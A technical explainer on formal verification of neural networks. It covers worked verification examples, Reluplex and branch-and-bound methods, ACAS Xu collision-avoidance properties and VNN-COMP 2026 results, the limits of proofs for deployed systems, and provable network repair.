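# Formal verification of neural controllers and perception: what was proved, what held in use, and what certifiers accepted

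## What is proved about a neural network, and what a deployed system needs

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that the network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right answer. Researchers turned to neural networks much later, starting with networks that steer autonomous machines. They moved on to image classifiers after it became clear that changes to an image too small for a person to see could change a classifier's answer. Since 2020, developers of verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, have compared them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The applications that motivate the work include aircraft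 collision avoidance, cameras on cars and aircraft, medical devices and industrial plant.

A neural controller turns measurements into an action or a recommendation. The networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, take five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and return a score for each of five possible advisories. A perception network turns raw sensor data, usually a camera image, into a description that other software can use, such as the position of a runway or the type of a road sign. Its input may be 150,000 pixel values, none of which means much alone.

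The two are alike inside. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights fixed by training, adds constants, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Much of verification relies on the fact that a network of ReLU units reduces to one linear formula once we fix which units are on and which are off.

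### What a specification looks like

A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It nearly always has the form "for all x in X, N(x) lies in Y", where N is the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods that all check specifications of this form. For a controller, engineers can often define X and Y in physical terms. One ACAS Xu property, used as an example in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. X is then a box, with one interval for each of the network's five input measurements.

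Perception is harder to specify because nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi remarks that this is the reason for training a network. Researchers usually settle for local robustness, which requires the network to keep giving an image its known label when every pixel can vary by up to some small amount ε. In several of the competition's image problems, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

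Both examples are network-level properties, which concern one network's outputs for a set of inputs, with no model of what happens next. A closed-loop property concerns how the network and the machine it steers behave together over time, for example that two aircraft never come too close. Checking a closed-loop property means computing the reachable set, which is all the states the system can get into from given starting states.

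### A two-unit example

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLU units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The specification is y ≤ 0.6 for every x in [0, 1]. It holds because y rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.5. A sketch is enough to see this, but a verifier has to prove the bound without one.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first unit receives [0, 1] and returns [0, 1]. The second receives [−0.5, 0.5] and returns [0, 0.5]. The smallest possible difference between these outputs is 0 − 0.5 and the largest is 1 − 0, so y lies in [−0.5, 1]. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it covers every output the network can produce and possibly others. Here it includes many outputs that the network cannot produce. For example, y = 1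 would require x = 1 in the first unit and x ≤ 0.5 in the second, but both units receive the same x, which interval arithmetic does not account for. If the whole range were below 0.6, the property would be proved. Because the range extends above 0.6, the method can neither prove nor disprove the property, and the result is "unknown".

Case splitting recovers the lost information. The second unit switches on at x = 0.5, so we split the input range there. For x ≤ 0.5, the second unit gives 0, and y = x, which is at most 0.5. For x ≥ 0.5, both units are on, and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases satisfy y ≤ 0.6 and together cover [0, 1], which completes the proof. The first unit needs no split because its input cannot be negative.

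The linear formula matters as much as the split, because interval arithmetic on just the right-hand half gives [0.5, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [0, 1], which is still too wide. Without the formula, the verifier would have to divide that half into five pieces of width 0.1 to bring the bound down to 0.6.

An intermediate method encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves the link to x. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.25. Substituting z = x − 0.5 puts y between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.25, so y lies in [0, 0.75]. This range is half as wide as the interval result but still too wide to prove the 0.6 bound, so a split is still necessary. The strongest current tools work much like this at scale, computing linear bounds first and splitting where the bounds are too loose, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification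 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves each property or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Splitting on every undecided ReLU is both sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.4, splitting would have found the counterexample x = 0.5, where y = 0.5, while interval arithmetic would again have returned "unknown".

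A complete verifier may have to check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n undecided units, because each one can double the number of cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex, the algorithm behind the first ACAS Xu proofs, faced this growth on networks of 300 units.

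An "unknown" may therefore reflect a loose method rather than a fault in the network. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 100 images of handwritten digits provably kept their label when the weights of one layer of the classifier shifted slightly. Their method proved this for 69 images, while an older one proved it for 13 on the same network and images.

### How far the tools reach

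In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which suggests that a strong verifier no longer takes many years to build.

A verification program can give wrong results even when its underlying method is sound. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, a high-ranking tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from another tool and one from the winner. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. They catch a false proof when another tool produces a counterexample, so they would miss an error that every tool made.

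### Proof, testing and statistical bounds

Testing evaluates a network only at chosen points. When the input space is practically infinite, this gives only empirical evidence, as Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) stress in the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*. If a network fails on one millionth of its input range, a million random tests have about a 37% chance of missing the failure, whereas a sound verifier cannot certify a range that contains it. Statistical bounds offer more than testing but less than proof. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes a method that samples random disturbances, estimates how often the network fails, and limits the error of an averaged estimate with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples, the chance that an observed rate is off by more than t is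 at most 2·exp(−2nt²). At 95% confidence, t = 0.01 requires about 18,000 samples. Levy and Perl cite aviation's limit for flight-critical functions, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and t = 10⁻⁹ would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Sharper formulas for rare events reduce that to roughly three billion samples without a failure, but the result is a rate per input, which must still be converted into a rate per hour. Sampling needs no access to the weights and works on networks of any size, but its bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. A proof assumes no distribution, so it yields no failure rate, and a single counterexample makes a property false even if no aircraft ever encounters that input.

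### From the network to the machine

Suppose a sound verifier has returned "holds". Before that result bears on the safety of a machine, five further conditions have to be met:

- the specification captures what safety requires;
- the program on board computes the same function as the mathematical model;
- the model of the machine's behaviour is right;
- the model of the sensor covers the inputs that really arrive;
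- the surrounding system uses the output in the way the specification assumes.

**A network can satisfy its specification and still be useless.** A network that outputs 0.3 for every x satisfies y ≤ 0.6, and a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. Agogino and colleagues ask that formal requirements be complete, meaning they cover all the necessary behaviour, and valid, meaning each requirement means what its writer intended. Engineers have to check validity by inspection and simulation, because the verifier takes the specification as given.

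**The verified network is usually a copy of the deployed one.** Developers train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format for the verifier, and then convert it again for the onboard computer, a process that may include removing unused parts. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary mistakes that occur at these steps, such as using a different convention for padding the edges of an image or preparing the data differently. After such a mistake, the proof is still valid, but it applies to a different computation from the one that runs on board. Rounding adds another difference, which is why *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats verifying the theoretical model and verifying the deployed network as separate problems.

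Even a faithful copy of the network is only one part of a program. Cordeiro and colleagues break the argument for the whole program into three steps. First, the network satisfies its specification. Second, any network that does so, combined with the code that converts real quantities into its inputs and its outputs back again, satisfies a property stated in real-world terms. Third, any component with that property makes the whole program behave as required. Verifiers handle the first step. The *Vehicle* project (2024) coined the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of linking that step to the other two, and built a specification language to bridge it. Suppose, for example, that x in the two-unit network is a distance of up to 200 metres, divided by 200. If the code divides by 100 instead, a reading of 150 metres enters the network as 1.5, outside the range that the proof covers. By luck,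 this particular network would still output 0.5.

**Only a closed-loop property describes how the machine behaves.** If y is a braking command, a proof that y never exceeds 0.6 does not show that the car stops in time, which also depends on its speed, mass, tyres and delays. A closed-loop proof includes equations for all of these, so any errors in the equations carry over into the proof. In one competition problem, on the stability of a small drone, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would have to handle only ReLU units. The resulting proofs apply to the drone as that network approximates it, rather than to the original equations.

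**Real inputs have no exact definition.** Engineers can describe an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, speed and place. But they have no exact way to translate "a wet runway at dusk" into a set of pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. These regions can be tiny. One competition problem, on indoor robot cameras, covers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another, on steering an aircraft along a taxiway, puts an image-generating network in front of the controller and lets four numbers vary: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the scene. This covers a much wider range of views, but only those the generator can produce.

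**The deployed software must also interpret the network's output correctly.** In ACAS Xu the advisory with the lowest score wins, so if the software picked the highest, a proved property would apply to the wrong advisory. The competition's object-detection problem is a subtler case. Its specification requires that at least one of the network's bounding boxes still identify the object after a small change to the image. Software that brakes for every box would also need a limit on false boxes, which the specification doesn't include.

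### Three stages of use

How far a network has progressed through the three stages of use matters as much as what was proved about it. A research prototype is software whose evidence comes from a verifier, stored data or simulation. A trial on real equipment uses the network with a physical vehicle, aircraft, device or plant under experimental conditions. An approved product has passed the regulatory review its field requires and may be used in service. Researchers can prove something about a network at any stage, but the proof does not move the network to the next stage.

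Verified networks are rarely the ones deployed, largely because researchers choose or build networks that verifiers can handle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* puts the practical limit at around a few million neurons. The competition's object detector has a much smaller core than the published design it comes from, and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its vision transformers, a type of image network that is normally deep, have two or three layers and label only about 60% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. The largest network, a well-known image classifier with 138 million parameters, is used at full size, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. Verifiers can run out of time even on classifiers trained to be provable. α,β-CROWN did so on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers, with 1,000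 seconds allowed for each question.

Industry's contributions tend to be prototypes too. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, and described them as a realistic use case for future avionics. Approving a product also takes much more evidence than a proof about its network. In European aviation, this wider body of evidence is called learning assurance.

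Deployed networks also change. Agogino and colleagues describe a common pattern in which developers collect data during operation, retrain offline and replace the deployed model with the new one. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier proof does not cover the new model, which needs its own.

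## Proofs about single collision-avoidance networks

Developers have tested verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks since 2017, and the yearly competition still includes them. The networks began as an attempt to save memory.

### A table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of systems that detect possible collisions and advise manoeuvres. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with given probabilities and costs. From this model they computed a score for every advisory in millions of discrete situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table for horizontal manoeuvres took up hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out entries where neighbouring scores hardly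 differed shrank it by a factor of 180, but it still took up more than 2 GB. It had to be under about 120 MB to fit older certified avionics.

The table has seven inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing θ, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship), the two speeds v_own and v_int, the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, it holds scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

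Julian and colleagues first trained a single network of about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They therefore trained 45 small networks with five inputs each, one for each combination of τ (nine values) and previous advisory (five values). The software runs only one of them at a time, which restored the lost speed with little change in total memory. In ten million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks led to 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Two changes to the training reduced the networks' rate to 1.45.

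Katz, Barrett and colleagues were the first to verify the 45 networks, in *Reluplex* (2017), which describes the networks as an early prototype and a potential replacement for the table. Each network they verified has 300 ReLU units, but each network in the final version in Julian and colleagues' paper has 270. The simulation results are therefore, strictly speaking, for different networks from the ones researchers usually verify.

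In 2018 Julian and colleagues wrote that ACAS Xu makes its decisions with a table, and they called neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics unprecedented. ACAS Xu flew successfully on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, two years before the first paper on compressing the table into a network. The tables had therefore been tried on real equipment, while the networks were research prototypes. The 2016 and 2018 papers date from when ACAS Xu was still in development, so they don't establish what a later standard specifies or whether any aircraft in service uses these networks. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has since made ACAS Xu one of three test cases in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that delivered its final report in 2024, but this was not an approval.

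### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues write the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property as one set of constraints. Any solution gives a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

Most of these constraints are linear. Each ReLU unit gets two variables, b for its input sum and f for its output, and linear equations connect each b to the outputs of the previous layer. The constraints f = max(0, b) are not linear, and the main idea of Reluplex is to let trial values violate them temporarily and correct those values later.

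The linear part uses simplex, a standard method that keeps a trial value for every variable and corrects any value that is outside its variable's limits. Each equation defines the variable on its left in terms of those on its right, and simplex can directly change only the variables on the right. To change a variable on the left, simplex must first pivot, rewriting the equation so that the variable swaps places with one on the right.

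The two-unit network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, illustrates how Reluplex works. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 0.5 and y = f₁ − f₂, where fᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ). To check that y stays below 0.4, for example, Reluplex searches for values that satisfy these equations with y ≥ 0.4.

1. Start from x = 0. This gives b₁ = 0, b₂ = −0.5, f₁ = f₂ = 0 and y = 0. Only y is outside its limits.
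2. Pivot y = f₁ − f₂ into f₁ = y + f₂ and set y to 0.4. Now f₁ is 0.4 as well.
3. The first ReLU pair no longer fits, because b₁ is still 0. Pivot b₁ = x into x = b₁ and set b₁ to 0.4. This moves x to 0.4 and b₂ to −0.1.
4. The second pair still fits, because max(0, −0.1) = 0. Everything now holds, and x = 0.4 is a counterexample.

The search never had to decide in advance whether a unit was on or off. For the specification y ≤ 0.6, which holds, repairs alone are not enough. The same steps lead to x = 0.6, where b₂ is 0.1 but f₂ is still 0. Raising f₂ to 0.1 pushes f₁ and then x up to 0.7, which raises b₂ again, and further repairs repeat the pattern, so f₂ never equals b₂. After five repairs to the same pair, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the unit off and one with it on. Only linear constraints remain in each case, and simplex shows that y cannot exceed 0.5.

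Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, which often settles whether a unit is on or off without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. They compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, allowing up to four hours per query. Reluplex solved every query within 93 seconds, while Gurobi, the next best, solved three.

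### Ten properties and ten days of computing

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, and three of them show the range. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. Each network advises the action with the lowest score.

- φ1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for COC is at most 1,500.
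- φ3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then COC does not have the lowest score.
- φ8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying almost the same way, when there is plenty of time before vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory was weak left. If −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then either COC or weak left has the lowest score.

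The table gives the results for all ten properties. Its last column compares the volume of inputs each one covers with the volume spanned by the full ranges of the five inputs, the ranges used in φ7.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, slow intruder: COC score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 | 1 in 5,000 |
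| φ2 | Same situation: COC not the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 | 1 in 5,000 |
| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | All proved | 8 | 1 in 40 million |
| φ4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: not COC | 42 | All proved | 3 | Zero volume (one exact heading) |
| φ5 | Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 | 1 in 176 million |
| φ6 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | Proved | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
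| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – | All |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previously weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 | 1 in 920 |
| φ9 | Intruder near, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 | 1 in 32 million |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | Proved | 6 | 1 in 29,000 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in proofs, 36 in counterexamples and 5 in timeouts. Excluding the timeouts, the checks took about ten days of computing. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program's proofs are not strictly guaranteed, because it used floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors.

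φ2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory COC can score worst even when the intruder is far away. In that case the specification was wrong. The counterexample to φ8, by contrast, was an input where the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

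They also checked one network's local robustness around five arbitrary inputs, using five sizes of input change. The advisory stayed the same for all five sizes at three of the inputs, but the larger changes could alter it at the other two.

### Rough bounds first, then splits

Most of Reluplex's computation goes to solving equations. The faster verifiers that followed combine linear bounds with case splits, a method called branch and bound. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe branch and bound as the method behind most modern verifiers. Their work builds on Marabou, a verifier that Katz and others developed after Reluplex.

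*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An approximate method, such as the straight-line bounds on each ReLU, computes p̂, the smallest margin by which the over-approximated outputs meet the specification. If p̂ is positive, the property holds and the search ends. If it is negative, the verifier splits on a ReLU unit and computes p̂ again for each of the two subproblems. The subproblems form a tree, and the verifier has a proof once every branch ends in a positive p̂. It can stop early if it finds an actual input that breaks the property.

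For the two-unit network and y ≤ 0.6, p̂ is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 before the split and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in each branch after it, so the proof takes three computations. Graphics processors can compute such bounds for many subproblems at once, which gives branch and bound much of its speed. For networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, the verifier can divide the input ranges into smaller boxes instead of splitting the units.

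Most recent work tries to avoid computing unnecessary bounds. Ren and colleagues observed that p̂ nearly always rises as a branch gets deeper, so their tool makes several splits at once and then searches for the depth at which p̂ turns positive. This cut average running time by 17–30% on five image classifiers. Elsaleh and colleagues record the on–off combinations that one query rules out and reuse them for stricter queries about the same network, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

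### The same networks in the 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu part of the 2026 competition has 186 questions, which cover φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, including a few combinations that Katz and colleagues had left out, and φ5 to φ10 on one network each. Each tool has 116 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violated. PyRAT proved φ1 in less than three seconds on every network, not counting start-up time. Reluplex had needed four and a half days for 41 of the networks and did not finish the other four. Better hardware accounts for part of that gap, but splitting clearly matters too, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties.

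On the ACAS Xu questions, Agate received 46 penalties for incorrect answers, ACT three and nnenum one. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them after the search, so its penalties were not necessarily for false proofs. For ACT and nnenum, the published totals do not show whether the errors were false proofs or unusable counterexamples. The organisers tightened their own checks in 2026. They had previously accepted counterexamples slightly outside the allowed inputs, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct.

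SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. It still answered 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions without a penalty, because the competition has no general way to tell a proof from a good guess. The same method received two penalties on a set of questions about image-generating networks.

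One remedy is to include questions with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 60 questions, some with built-in counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on these questions, and α,β-CROWN itself received one. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Would the properties prevent a collision?

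Tools can now check the original properties in seconds, so the choice of properties matters more than it did in 2017. Katz and colleagues chose the original ones, and their team included Julian and Kochenderfer, who had helped create the networks. They wanted to show that the networks give no unnecessary turn advisories, give consistent advisories within a region, and do not advise strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated. They did not derive the list from an aviation requirement or present it as complete. The 2026 competition tested another kind of property, monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as an input rises. All 50 of these new ACAS Xu properties were false. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received the definitions of these properties, so it is unclear whether the violations matter for safety.

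The proofs cover little of the input space. Property φ1 covers about 0.02% of it (4,812/60,760 × 55/1,100 × 60/1,200), and on most of the networks that is nearly everything Reluplex proved. Volume is a crude measure, because encounters are not spread evenly across the space and a small region just before a collision may matter more than a huge one where nothing happens. But the proved regions close to the intruder are the smallest.

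φ1 does not even determine the advisory. It limits the score for COC to 1,500, and a turn could still score lower and win. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, give as an example of the proved properties that the system does not alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. That is the natural reading in words, but it is stronger than either φ1 or φ2.

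φ3 sounds closer to safety, since it rules out COC when an intruder is coming straight at the ownship. With both aircraft at the required speeds, however, they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet away, that leaves at most 0.93 seconds, which is less than the one-second interval between advisories. A strong turn would move the ownship sideways by about 22 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, an alert that first appears within the range of φ3 comes too late to help. To prevent the collision, the network would have to advise a turn much earlier and keep to a consistent direction, and φ3 requires neither.

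The surrounding software further weakens the guarantee that φ3 provides. According to Julian and colleagues, a filter in ACAS Xu supplies several possible states of the intruder, each with a weight, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. Suppose lower scores are better and two states are equally likely, one with the intruder slightly to the left and the other with it slightly to the right. In the first, a right turn scores 0, clear of conflict (COC) scores 1 and a left turn scores 10. In the second, the turn scores are swapped. The network satisfies φ3 in both states because COC is never the best choice. But on average each turn scores 5 and COC scores 1, so the system advises COC.

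Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the advisories avoids collisions, which requires a model of the whole encounter. Genin and colleagues tried a shortcut on a much simpler problem, a two-dimensional game in which an intruder tries to hit an aircraft that can only accelerate up or down. They used the equations of motion to find the critical states, where the aircraft can still escape but only if it acts correctly at once. If the network chooses a safe action in every critical state, an aircraft that starts where escape is possible will never collide in this game. The condition concerns one network's outputs, so a solver can check it without simulating any flights.

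They trained a network with two layers of 16 units and divided the game's states into 23.2 million cells, of which about 185,000 were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of the critical cells, or 12%, and found counterexamples in more than 90% of the rest. Some of these counterexamples may be due to the coarse grid, which treats some non-critical states as critical. In a random sample of encounters, only 9.9% entered a critical cell, so a network like this could do well in most simulated flights and still fail in most of the situations where its choice decides the outcome.

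## Repairing a network so that it meets a specification

When Katz and colleagues found that one ACAS Xu network violated property φ8, they planned to retrain it. Retraining may remove a violation, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it can change the network's outputs on any other input. It also needs the original training data, which the developer may no longer have. In provable repair, an algorithm instead computes a modified network that is guaranteed to meet the specification.

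### The smallest change that works

Let N_θ be a network with weights θ. The repair problem is to find new weights θ′ that

minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖ subject to N_θ′(x) ∈ Y for all x ∈ X.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the sum of the weight changes or the largest one. Engineers prefer a small change because it is more likely to preserve what already works.

A network with output y = w·h and w = 2 violates the requirement that y ≤ 4 for every h in [1, 3], because its output at h = 3 is 6. The requirement covers infinitely many values of h, but y is linear in h, so it is enough to check the two endpoints. The constraints there are w ≤ 4 and 3w ≤ 4, and the smallest change that meets both lowers w from 2 to 4/3.

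This repair also changes outputs that did not need to change. At h = 0.5, which is outside the region, the output falls from 1 to 0.67. At h = 1.5, it falls from 3, which already met the limit, to 2.

The choice of norm also matters, because a repair that makes a smaller change to the parameters under one norm can make a larger change to the network's behaviour. Suppose the repair may also add a constant b, so that y = w·h + b. Minimising the sum of the two changes again gives w = 4/3, with b = 0. Minimising the larger of the two gives w = 1.5 and b = −0.5, so neither parameter moves by more than 0.5. But this second repair moves the output at h = 0.5 to 0.25, which is further from its original value than the first repair moves it.

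Rounding can undo a repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. If the onboard computer stores weights in steps of 1/8, a weight of 4/3 becomes 1.375, and the output at h = 3 is 4.125, which breaks the limit again. The paper also explains that repair is harder in general than verification, because a verifier looks for one bad input, while a repair tool has to find a change that leaves no bad inputs.

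### Why changing one layer gives a linear program

Changing a weight in a ReLU network usually changes both the slope of a unit's output and the point where the unit switches on. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(w·x − 0.5), raising w from 1 to 2 doubles the slope of the second unit's output and moves its switching point from x = 0.5 to x = 0.25. Because these switching points move, provable repair is NP-hard even for a single layer.

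Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy stays unchanged and determines only which units are on. The repair changes only the other copy, which computes the values. In the example, the second unit still switches on at x = 0.5 however the repair changes w.

With the switches fixed, the output for any given input is a linear function of the weights in any one layer. If two layers change at once, the output is no longer linear in the changes, because (w₁ + Δ₁)(w₂ + Δ₂) contains the product Δ₁Δ₂.

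Fixed switches also make it possible to repair a whole region. They divide the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, and the repair doesn't move the boundaries. As with w·h, it is enough to check the corners of each piece. Suppose the two-unit network has to satisfy y ≤ 0.4 for x in [0, 1], and the repair may change the output weights a and c in

y = a·ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(x − 0.5),

both of which start at 1. The pieces are [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with corners at 0, 0.5 and 1. The output at 0 is always 0, and the other two corners give 0.5a ≤ 0.4 and a − 0.5c ≤ 0.4. The smallest total change sets a to 0.8 and leaves c alone. Minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time. If the program has no solution, no repair of that layer exists in this two-copy form.

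Finding all the linear pieces was practical only for one- or two-dimensional slices of the input space. The repair also doubles the number of parameters and can make the network's output discontinuous. For example, if the repair sets w to 2 in the copy that computes values, the second unit's output jumps from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5.

### Editing several layers or adding a patch

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network without the second copy. Their tool, APRNN, adds inequalities to the linear program that keep each unit on or off, as it was before the repair, at the points being repaired. This rules out some valid repairs, but the result is an ordinary network with the same structure. APRNN changes the weights of one layer and the biases (added constants) of that layer and all later ones, so no two unknowns are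 multiplied together and the program stays linear. In their small example, the outputs at two inputs were 0.25 and −0.25 and had to come within 0.1 of zero. Changing one weight from −1 to −0.4 and one bias from −0.5 to −0.2 achieved this, but also moved the output at x = 4, which the specification did not cover, from 0.5 to 0.8.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes another approach, which splits a network into consecutive sub-networks and repairs one layer in each. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur took networks that violated properties from the yearly verification competition and, within 45 seconds, edited them to satisfy those properties. Their *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extended provable edits to limits on how fast an output may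 change with its inputs.

REASSURE, the tool Fu and Li (2021) present in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, keeps the original weights and adds the output of a small patch network to the original output. The patch applies a linear correction on the faulty piece and fades to zero just outside it. For y = 2h, the correction 1 − h works on [1, 3] because the sum, h + 1, is at most 4 there. At h = 0.5 the patch is off and the output is still 1. The patch also switches off above h = 3. If it fades over a distance of 0.1, the output climbs from 4 at h = 3 to 6.2 at h = 3.1, so the repair barely helps when a sensor reading is slightly outside the specified range. Fu and Li prove that a sufficiently steep patch never makes a correct neighbouring piece incorrect, but "correct" here means only that the piece meets the written specification.

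### Results on ACAS Xu and image networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples that includes the failures. The table gives their results on three networks. Where they tried two fine-tuning settings, it shows the one that reduced accuracy less.

| Network and failures | Method | Gain on unseen failures | Loss on correct inputs | Time |
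|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 10 slices of φ8 | Provable | 95% fixed | None | 21 s |
| | Fine-tuning | 96% fixed | 12% broken | Stopped after 78 min |
| Photographs, 752 images | Provable, best layer | Not tested | 5.3 points | 8 min |
| | Fine-tuning | Not tested | 13.4 points | 2 h 33 min |
| Digits in fog, 100 lines | Provable, second layer | 43 points | 2.4 points | 11 min |
| | Provable, last layer | 46 points | 5.9 points | 18 s |
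| | Fine-tuning | 60 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 s |

The ACAS Xu repair only partly enforced φ8. Because the property covers a five-dimensional region, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten random two-dimensional slices of it. φ8 accepts either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express that choice, so they required whichever of the two the original network had ranked higher at each corner. Only the last layer could be repaired. The new network provably satisfies φ8 on those slices. Of 5,466 known counterexamples elsewhere, the repair corrected 5,176, and the network still violates φ8 at the other 290. This was still a large advance on an earlier method, which had repaired only three single inputs after running for days.

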